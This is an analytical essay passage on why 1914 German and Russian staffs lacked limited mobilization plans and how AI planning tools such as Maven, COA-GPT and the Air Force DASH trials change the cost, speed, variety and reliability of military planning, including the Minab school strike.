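General Hermann von Staab, a railway specialist, took Moltke's reply as an insult to his profession. In a 1925 book, he argued that the railways could have put four armies in the east by 15 August and left three in the west. Van Evera agrees that German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty. The claim has some support. The army had to bring its units up to strength before marching in either direction, which would have given the railway department nearly five days to prepare new schedules. The eastern plan was also only about a year out of date, if its papers were still usable. But the department had not even finished the recalculation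 it began in 1913, and Staab had eleven years to work out a plan he never had to carry out. His book probably shows that part of the army could have turned east, but the Kaiser had asked to turn all of it.

### Why the plans were missing

A staff might have no plan for an unlikely war because planning it took time away from the likely one. Every deployment needed its own timetable, which officers had to keep up to date. This may have mattered in Berlin, but it is a less convincing explanation for St. Petersburg, where the General Staff had time for much less likely wars. Sergeev lists three scenarios for a campaign in the Caucasus, including a war against the Ottoman Empire alone, which Russian planners considered the least likely of the three. They also studied landing 200,000 men on the Bosporus and the Black Sea coast, but dropped the idea because of the expense and the coolness of Russia's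 allies. Still, a partial mobilization that could grow into a general one would have been unusually hard to design, because the staff would have had to check that the army could switch safely from one to the other on any day.

Another explanation is that officers preferred to attack. This fits the plans they had, but it does not explain why these two plans were missing. A war against Austria-Hungary alone would have suited Alekseev, who wanted to march on Budapest, and the German eastern deployment would also have led to an offensive. Russian officers also did not want every possible attack. The French kept asking them to advance from Poland toward Berlin in the first weeks of a war, but no Russian plan included this.

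Van Evera explains the plans more by what officers believed than by what they preferred. If attackers have a large advantage, an unguarded frontier is extremely dangerous. Limited plans then look reckless, and so does improvising, because the enemy can exploit the confusion before it clears. He argues that if the two staffs had understood how strong the defense was, they would have been drawn to flexible plans for a single front. By this account, the generals' technical warnings were partly judgments about warfare, but ministers could not easily recognize them as such.

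The remaining explanation is that officers expected, with good reason, that any limited war would spread. Bethmann had told the German parliament in 1912 that Germany would come resolutely to Austria-Hungary's aid if a third country attacked it, so Russia was unlikely to fight Austria-Hungary alone. Germany was about as unlikely to fight Russia alone, because France and Russia had promised to help each other against Germany in a convention that Russia ratified in 1893. Moltke (1914) wrote in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum for Bethmann, that the rest of Europe would take only "a general human interest" in Austria and Serbia if their conflict did not threaten to draw others in. He thought a war on two fronts was inevitable. Yanushkevich later said that Russia had known it would have to fight Germany too, and that a partial mobilization might have brought "a terrible disaster".

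Van Evera suggests that if Russian officers thought a partial mobilization was dangerous, they also had a reason not to plan one, since civilians might then use the plan. He points to signs that they exaggerated its difficulties to ministers, but admits that there is little direct evidence of why the plan was missing. His suggestion is plausible, but on 24 July Yanushkevich told the foreign minister that the army could carry out a partial mobilization, which he would hardly have done if he had been deliberately keeping the option from civilians. Yanushkevich was new to his post, however, and may not have known what his subordinates had left out, or why.

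Staff papers from before the crisis would separate these explanations better than memoirs, whose writers all knew how the war had gone. If workload was the obstacle, the files should contain complaints about shortages of time and railway officers, and the staff should have neglected other unlikely wars as well. If the officers simply preferred attacking, they should have rejected defensive limited plans and kept offensive ones. If they judged that war would spread, that judgment should appear in their assessments of what Germany or France would do, and the plans should have changed when those assessments did. France and Russia had been allies for about twenty years when Moltke dropped the eastern plan in 1913, so the alliance alone cannot explain the timing, though a growing certainty that France would fight might. Van Evera's suggestion needs more specific evidence, such as a finished draft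 that officers withheld, or a note warning against showing one to ministers.

Whether faster planning would have helped also depends on why the staffs had not prepared other options. If they lacked time, it would have. But officers who thought an option dangerous, or who did not want ministers to have it, would have had no reason to ask for it, however quickly someone could have drafted it.

### Whether a partial mobilization could have held

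Van Evera doubts that the missing Russian plan mattered much. In his view, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew about the general one. Jagow told the Russians on 29 July that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary would force Germany to mobilize too. If Van Evera is right, Russia would have faced war with Germany even with a perfectly prepared partial mobilization. According to *The First World War*, Count Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, thought that both his own country and Germany had to answer the partial mobilization with a full one.

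Trachtenberg draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same news. He thinks it turned Bethmann toward a settlement. Bethmann told Vienna that Germany would not let itself be dragged "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration". On this reading, the partial mobilization was having the effect Sazonov had wanted until the general mobilization interrupted it.

Germany's next actions fit Trachtenberg's account better. If its leaders decided on war on 29 July, they waited almost two days before ordering even a preliminary mobilization, perhaps so that Russia would put itself in the wrong, as Fischer thought. But Van Evera himself writes that the German peace efforts after 29 July were probably a late attempt to change course, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to attack made that same day. He attributes the attempt to the loss of British neutrality. Grey's warning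 reached Berlin on the same day as the news from Russia, so the timing does not show which of them prompted Bethmann to act.

A general Russian mobilization cut into the time that the German war plan allowed for defeating France, which Sass (2014), in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, puts at six weeks. A mobilization in the south used up less of that time, provided that it stayed in the south. German leaders had reason to doubt that it would, because the districts facing Germany had been preparing since 26 July, and on the 29th Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. To reassure Berlin, Russia would also have had to keep those districts from preparing, which its generals thought far too risky.

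If Trachtenberg is right, Russia could safely have maintained a partial mobilization, which might have given the talks several more days. According to an account on Oxford University Press's blog (2014), Berchtold listened "pale and silent" as the German ambassador gave him Bethmann's message over breakfast on 30 July. Berchtold then told the Russians that his apparent refusal to negotiate had been a misunderstanding and that he was ready for friendly discussions, but he would not give way on any point of the ultimatum to Serbia. Meanwhile, his ambassador in Russia was assuring Vienna that the partial mobilization was a bluff.

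## The cost of planning and what AI changes in it

The Russian and German staffs may have lacked the plans their governments wanted in 1914 partly because every plan took so much work. A staff that needs months to prepare one deployment has to decide which wars to prepare for, and in a crisis its government has to rely on the plans that exist. AI could ease this constraint if most of the work is in the drafting. But a plan also needs trained units, ships, ammunition and accurate information about the enemy, and these may be as hard to obtain as before.

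### From the German timetable to the American deployment list

Germany's planning year began on 1 April, when a new deployment plan replaced the previous one. Over the preceding months, the chief of the General Staff settled how many corps would go to each front, the railway department gave each corps its lines and times, and headquarters around the country rewrote their mobilization calendars to match. If an officer spent only ten minutes on each of the 20,800 trains for the call-up, he would need about 430 eight-hour days. The staff had to go over everything again the next year. Keeping the eastern plan current meant doing much of this work twice, although Moltke thought the war it covered was very unlikely.

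The American armed forces have a similar document, a database called the time-phased force and deployment data, or TPFDD. Each line lists the size and weight of one unit or load of cargo, its starting point, the ports it leaves from and arrives at, its final destination, the day it will be ready, and the earliest and latest days it may arrive. Planners begin with the order in which the commander wants forces to arrive and work backward to the home bases. Transport specialists then check the list against the available aircraft, ships and ports. If twenty ships are due in a week at a port that can unload ten, the planners change the dates and the specialists check again.

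A large plan has thousands of these lines. Around the year 2000, the full cycle for a major war plan took about two years, and by the end some of the units on the list had changed their equipment or moved. Starting without a finished list was worse. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had only a draft plan for defending Saudi Arabia. Its officers had to build the deployment list while the first units were on their way, and in the early weeks they had trouble telling what would arrive when.

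Donald Rumsfeld, who became defense secretary in 2001, thought the whole process was too slow. The existing plan for invading Iraq called for several hundred thousand troops and a buildup lasting months, and from late 2001 he had Central Command rewrite it repeatedly. When the forces began to move, he also set aside the single deployment list and instead separately approved Central Command's requests for particular groups of units. This let him keep the force small and add to it in steps while the United States was still negotiating at the United Nations. The effort is a good example of the recombining that Krasner described, and it took more than a year.

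The standard list, however, had tied each combat unit to the truck companies, port crews and military police that it depended on. Approving units separately broke many of these ties. Some support units arrived well after the troops they were meant to supply, and some reservists had only a few days' notice. The improvised deployment left the advance short of transport, but the invading force still reached Baghdad in three weeks. The later shortage of troops to control the country resulted from Rumsfeld's choice of a small force, and a complete list for that force would not have prevented it.

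In December 2005 Rumsfeld approved a reform, Adaptive Planning, that aimed for this kind of flexibility without giving up the list. Its goal was to produce a major plan in one year, and eventually in six months or less. Commanders had to discuss their assumptions and options with the secretary at several points during planning, instead of bringing him a finished plan, and their staffs were to update the plan whenever an assumption changed. The reform relied on better software, which came slowly, and the military kept using its older deployment database well into the 2010s. The meetings were easier to introduce, but they took up the time of the secretary and his senior officers, and faster drafting does not give these people more time.

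### Which plans are worth writing

A simple model shows how drafting costs limit the number of plans. Suppose that a staff writes a plan only if

p · L > d + r

where p is the chance of using the plan, L is the loss it would avoid, d is the cost of drafting it and r is the cost of keeping forces ready for it. The numbers here are purely an illustration. Five possible plans have expected benefits (p · L) of 50, 20, 10, 5 and 2, and readiness costs 3 for each. The table gives the net benefit when drafting costs 12 and when it costs 0.1.

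| Expected benefit | Net benefit, drafting at 12 | Net benefit, drafting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 46.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 16.9 |
| 10 | −5 | 6.9 |
| 5 | −10 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −13 | −1.1 |

When the cost of drafting falls, the staff writes four plans instead of two. A fifth would not be worth having even if drafting were free, because keeping it ready would cost more than the benefit it would bring. The total net benefit rises from 40 to 72.6. Of this 32.6 gain, 23.8 comes from the lower cost of drafting the original two plans, and only 8.8 comes from the two new ones. We would expect the new plans to add little if staffs already prepare for the wars that matter most, though a plan that was unlikely to be used can become very valuable once a crisis makes it the one leaders want.

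The result also depends on the cost of keeping each plan ready. If that cost is 10 per plan instead of 3, a lower drafting cost raises the number of plans only from one to two. But if several plans can use the same forces, keeping an extra one ready may cost almost nothing. Russia's two variants of 1912 needed little extra preparation, since only one army went to a different front in each. If drafting takes hours, the staff also has less reason to keep finished plans, because it can write one when it knows what the crisis is about. It still has to arrange the fuel stocks and harbor agreements years earlier, so it has to guess which plans will need them.

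The model also assumes that the staff wants every plan whose value exceeds the work of preparing it. The Russian officers may not have wanted a partial mobilization, and in that case faster drafting would not have produced a plan for one. But if a minister had asked for a plan well before the crisis, faster drafting would have made it harder for them to tell him they lacked the time.

### Maven and the air war on Iran

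The best-documented AI planning tool in use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. When a user picks a target, the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models search reports, answer questions about them and suggest courses of action.

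Most of the saving seems to come from bringing the data together. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. By his figures, software that halved the collection time would free enough hours for about 17 times as much analysis. Commanders decide how their staffs use the freed hours, and may prefer more targets or fewer analysts to more analysis.

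The most widely repeated figure is that 20 people with Maven can do the targeting work of 2,000. It comes from an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This suggests a very large saving in staff work, but it compares exercises with a war, and the corps had helped develop the software and knew it unusually well. The figure also covers only finding and striking targets, which is one part of a war plan, so it doesn't show that 20 people could now prepare an invasion.

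The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in its air war on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, but it does not say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of 8 April that gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, claimed that AI tools could turn work that had taken hours or days "into seconds" and that people still made every final decision to shoot. He did not name the systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

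These totals are weak evidence of how quickly staffs replanned. Planners can prepare a first-day target list long before a war, and the number of strikes depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range. The pace also fell during the war. Cooper reported 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, or roughly 410 a day after the opening day. The White House total implies about 290 a day from the twelfth day to the thirty-eighth. If drafting had been the main limit, the pace should have held steady or risen as staffs gained practice. More likely, US forces ran short of worthwhile targets, sorties or munitions. President Trump reportedly said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target".

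Officials have published many figures on how much the staffs used Maven. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next. The peak daily volume of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, rose more than fortyfold. But the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the tools had produced in Iran. Heavy use shows that the staffs found the software convenient, but it isn't evidence that their plans were better.

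There is little outside evidence on quality. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The current version may do much better, since the image models have had two more years of development. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigor, but cites no test that compares the two.

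Planning a whole campaign is harder than listing targets. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has studied two parts of it: resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning each day's flights, which normally takes 72 hours. It argues that decision-support systems could do both faster and with fewer people, a forecast based on case studies. CSET finds that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slide presentations or in spreadsheets that no other unit uses. Making a new deployment list would involve the same problem, because software can rearrange thousands of lines in minutes, but somebody in each unit still has to know how many of its trucks are running.

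### What stays expensive

Faster planning does not add ships, shorten voyages or build missiles, and a long-range missile takes many months to make. If a staff drafts ten plans that all depend on the same stock of missiles, the military can fully carry out only one or two of them. A president who is shown all ten and does not know this might think he has more choice than he does.

An ally can hold up a plan by refusing consent, however well the staff has prepared it. In 2003 the US 4th Infantry Division was due to invade Iraq from Turkey, and ships with its equipment waited in the eastern Mediterranean for permission to unload. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favor, but with 19 abstentions the motion fell short of the majority it needed. The ships had to go through the Suez Canal to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq only after Baghdad had fallen. Better software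 could have produced the Kuwait version of the plan on the day of the vote, but the equipment would still have spent weeks at sea.

Bases need physical protection as well as a place in the plan. Before the war with Iran, the US Army moved part of a supply headquarters to Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, about 65 miles from Iran. An Iranian drone killed six soldiers there on 1 March 2026. Witnesses told CBS News (*Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*) that nobody had fortified the site against such drones, and that they had seen intelligence before the war showing it on an Iranian target list. But an Army investigation found that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent casualties. Whoever is right, building shelters for a headquarters takes much longer than changing the line in a plan that sets its location.

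Rehearsal takes time too. A brigade that gets a new plan at noon cannot have practiced it by evening, however good the plan is. Allison warned that leaders cannot count on programs nobody has rehearsed, and this applies just as much to plans drafted by software. Rehearsing a new plan matters less for air strikes, where crews repeat much the same program against different targets, which may be why AI planning has advanced furthest there.

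Legal review and the protection of civilians also take staff time, though a government can choose to do less of both. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon program from 2022 that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Its end makes comparisons with earlier wars harder, because some of the speed that officials credit to AI may come from skipping checks.

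Planning software can become hard to replace. A staff may be able to rewrite its plans in minutes but still need months to change the software it uses. Maven's language features ran on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by ordering its suppliers to remove Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then admitted that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to another on its classified networks.

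### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. KEYT reports that Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults. All the detailed accounts so far attribute the strike to old information that US staffs had several chances to correct.

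The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). Satellite images later showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency data that Central Command received still labeled the building a military target.

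Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database for developing targets. Other staff reviewed the building in later years without updating that database. Organizations had trouble passing on what they knew long before AI, as Allison's model would predict. Faster planning made the consequences worse, because one wrong entry could pass into a strike plan within minutes. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists just as quickly. The school would have stayed on the list as a military building, however often staff repeated this process, until somebody corrected the entry.

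Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI to be one of several causes. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on the same investigation, adds that the administration's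 order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalizing targets.

The March and September accounts are compatible. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, and Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff mistakenly assumed that the software ran a check that it did not run. This is close to automation bias, except that the software had produced no assessment of the building's current use, and officers were reassured by the lack of a warning. It is less clear how the school got onto the day's list. Klare mentions a preliminary assessment that it had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but he also calls the role of AI unclear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000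 targets on the first day, but this does not show that the school was among them.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored this for "expediency". This does not fit easily with the idea that staff were waiting for a warning. Perhaps the platform could detect that an entry was old but not that the building had become a school. If so, officers may have grown used to warnings that applied to a large part of the list. In that case, more warnings would not have helped much, and officers needed either more time or fewer targets.

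Suppose checking one target properly, by comparing recent images with old ones and searching other databases, takes two hours. Checking a thousand targets would then take 2,000 hours. A cell of 20 people working ten hours a day would need ten days, while a cell of 2,000 would need only one hour of work from each person. The older, larger cells spent most of their time gathering data, so they may not have checked targets any better. But a commander who cuts staff in proportion to the time saved on drafting also loses the people who could have done the checking.

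The same point changes the five-plan illustration. Suppose that 4 of the 12 units of drafting effort go to checking information, and that AI reduces only the other 8, to 0.1. Each plan then takes 7.1 units, including readiness, and the staff has capacity for three plans instead of four. If it skips the checking, it can add the fourth plan, but all four will be less reliable.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the US administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings, although KEYT reports that Central Command had received the results of an independent investigation in April. In October,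 Pentagon officials were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Most of what is known about AI's role therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software, staff cuts or their predecessors.

Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. If they work, AI could reduce the work of checking plans as well as drafting them, and the staff in the illustration could prepare its fourth plan and still check it properly. At Minab, such a tool would have had to find the analyst's note in an unconnected system, or compare satellite images from before and after the fence went up. An officer would then have needed enough time, on a day with more than a thousand targets,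 to review the result and take the school off the list.

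## AI-generated courses of action and how much they differ

Software can now write dozens of courses of action in the time a staff needs to write one. This would make war plans less rigid if it gave leaders an option they had lacked. In July 1914 Sazonov wanted a way to mobilize without threatening Germany, so another plan for attacking it would not have helped him. The value of fast drafting therefore depends on how many of the drafts a force could carry out and how much they differ from one another.

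### How COA-GPT writes a plan

COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory, is a good example because its developers published the instructions they gave it. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a version built on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI released in late 2023. The developers did not retrain the model for military work, but put all the information it needed for the task in the prompt, the text a user gives a model to work from.

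The prompt begins with standing instructions that tell the model it assists a military commander. They include short excerpts from Army doctrine, which name six forms of maneuver, such as envelopment and frontal attack, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The instructions also list the commands the model may give to units.

The staff then adds the mission, the terrain and the forces. In the published test, the mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The terrain description gave the names and coordinates of four bridges, and a list gave the type and position of every unit on both sides. One version of the system could also read a map image.

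Within seconds the model returns a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit. The software draws the commands as arrows on a map. An officer reviews the map and types comments in plain English, and the model revises the plan to fit them. Once the officer approves the plan, the software runs it through a simulation several times and reports the score and the losses. In the published test, people revised each plan before the simulation, so they could not use the results to improve it.

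The simulation was a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units faced 17 enemy ones. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. To keep the comparison fair, they wrote two comments in advance and applied both to every plan. In one, they instructed both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. In the other, they instructed the ground force to split into two groups and move toward the enemy artillery.

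Even without comments, plans from the text-only version scored higher on average than software that had learned the scenario over many thousands of simulated battles. The best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. But the expert, playing with a mouse and keyboard, could react during the battle, while each of COA-GPT's units followed its first command until the end, even though the system could write a new plan in seconds. The friendly force also lost more units under COA-GPT's plans than under the other methods, which Goecks and Waytowich think may be due to this lack of adjustment.

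The laboratory has developed COA-GPT considerably since then. In July 2026 soldiers tried it at Project Convergence, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California, where they could give it directions by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) still calls it an experimental platform. Other countries are working on similar systems. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean design that covers the whole planning process. It warns that plans depend heavily on what the staff expects the enemy to do, so an early mistake about the enemy can spoil every later option.

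### The Air Force's speed trials

The most widely quoted figures on AI planning come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, teams had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

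The claim that AI was 400 times faster compares the time per option. The staff needed 960 seconds for three options, or 320 seconds each, which is 400 times the software's 0.8 seconds each. A commander waiting for a full set of options would get it 120 times faster from the software, in 8 seconds instead of 960.

Neither figure includes the time needed to check the options. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the program, said that not all of the AI's options were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. If an officer needed two minutes to check each option for such errors, ten options would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write its three. With checking included, the software's options take about 121 seconds each, and its speed advantage falls from 400 times to about 2.6 times. This comparison slightly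 understates the software's advantage because the staff's options need checking too, though the officers who wrote them have already thought about many of the details.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) was more enthusiastic. It reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted that the tone of this account differed from the general's. The two accounts may not conflict, since people under time pressure also make many mistakes. But two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those were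 valid, each problem would have about 90 invalid solutions that looked much like the valid ones.

The AI tools had a clearer lead in quality in DASH-3, held in September 2025. The problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable, compared with 97 percent of the best tool's options. The tools were "up to 90% faster", which means they took as little as a tenth of the time.

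The 97 percent figure is for the best of the tools that six companies entered, and the Air Force has not published results for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers put the participants under pressure and chose problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents before the exercise, and people forgot or misremembered some of them. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so its software could use them, which a staff in a real crisis might not have time to do.

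The organizers also added weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully represent it. Weather caused the one error that General Claude described in DASH-2, so the 97 percent figure may be too high for real operations. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that units can carry out. The trial is good evidence that software can beat tired people at absorbing a new and well-organized set of facts, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with an experienced staff working on a familiar problem.

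In a May 2026 trial covered by DefenseScoop, the Air Force combined tools from the first three sprints. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further sprint that ended by early September 2026. Ohlund said this sprint focused on game theory and problems without a perfect answer. Henley gives no viability figures to compare with those from 2025.

### Many options, few alternatives

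The DASH results give the number of options and the share that would work. They do not measure variety. Ecologists have a simple way to do this for species, and it works for plans as well. Sort the options into groups of similar ones, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the share of options in each group. The effective number of options is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose software writes ten options. Seven are versions of the same frontal attack, two are versions of a flank attack, and one is a blockade. The effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of each kind's squared share, is 1 / (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 1.9. A human staff that writes only three options, each of a different kind, has an effective number of 3, which is more variety than the software's ten options provide.

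Commanders usually see a shortlist rather than all ten options, so they may never see the blockade. If someone picks three of the ten at random, there is a 29 percent chance that all three are frontal attacks and only a 12 percent chance that the shortlist contains one of each kind. With 300 options per problem, the variety a commander sees depends almost entirely on how the staff or the software chooses the shortlist.

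The result also depends on who groups the plans. In the COA-GPT scenario, a brigade commander would treat crossings at four different bridges as four separate plans, because each needs different roads and artillery positions. A foreign minister would probably group them together, since in every case the army crosses the river and attacks. Ohlund's example of variety is a bomber that can approach its target from several directions, each requiring different supporting aircraft. These differences matter to the crew, but options of this kind would not have helped the Kaiser on 1 August 1914, when he wanted to attack Russia instead of France.

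Research on language models suggests that asking the same model again is a poor way to get a different idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. Models from different companies often gave similar answers, so using several of them helped less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one large set of test results, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than an independent source would be.

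Metaphors are very different from military plans, and a staff gives a model much more detail than a one-line request. Models can also differ a great deal in strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In one crisis over an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself in the same crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert, in 40 turns. A headquarters that consulted only one of these models would have gotten a very different idea of what was normal depending on which one it used.

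The scores in the COA-GPT test also hint at how much the plans varied. The same plan plays out almost the same way each time in StarCraft II, so most of the spread in the scores came from differences between the plans. After the two standard comments, the scores rose and their spread narrowed, possibly only because the comments removed bad plans. But a commander who gives the same guidance on every draft will tend to make the drafts alike, even if the software could have produced more varied ones.

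### When the first draft comes from a machine

Staffs can end up considering a less varied set of options even when the software produces no more options than they would have. People who see a proposal early tend to judge everything afterward against it, which psychologists call anchoring. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a case from a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had access to Donovan, a military AI system that ran on the language model GPT-4o, and asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan ignored limits on resources but looked reasonable, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, they saw that it would not work. One member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

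This example illustrates both anchoring and automation bias well, but it is weak evidence of how common they are, because it comes from one team in one game and human staffs also get attached to bad plans. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Wilcox and Metcalf argue that language models cannot reason about things without precedent, and so cannot prompt people to think of them. They draw this conclusion from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which student strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the instructor had to point out the omission. The exercise does not support their conclusion, because Taiwan comes up often in writing about China, and a different question might well have led Donovan to mention it. The exercise does show that a model can overlook the same thing as the group using it, in which case its agreement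 makes the group more confident without making it more likely to be right.

In a trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students worked mostly by hand and two worked with AI agents, each with its own documents and instructions. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that the larger team took about five hours and the smaller team two, or about 70 person-hours against four. The two students' briefing was 60 percent equivalent to the other team's, or 90 percent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams. It lacked some risk assessments because the students' instructions to the agents had gaps.

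The teams were doing mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require and what it has to work with. They had not yet started writing courses of action, so the trial provides little evidence of how varied those would be. The scoring would not have rewarded variety either, because it counted a fresh reading of the problem as a departure from the human version. Cutting staff to match such savings would also leave fewer people to suggest alternatives.

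The same college found AI more promising for testing options. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers used a language model to judge the results of moves in a wargame. They completed nine turns in less than three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. On the sixth turn, the model also identified a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed. The extra turns let the AI-assisted groups try an alternative course of action and a branch in which chemical contamination closed a supply base. Staffs are more likely to take a second option seriously if they can test it properly.

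However, the officers had to correct the model repeatedly. It underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, and earlier versions had shown an unacceptable bias toward the friendly side. These errors could push a staff toward attack even if the model was not otherwise biased toward attacking, because a bold offensive will look better than it is if a simulation understates the enemy's fire.

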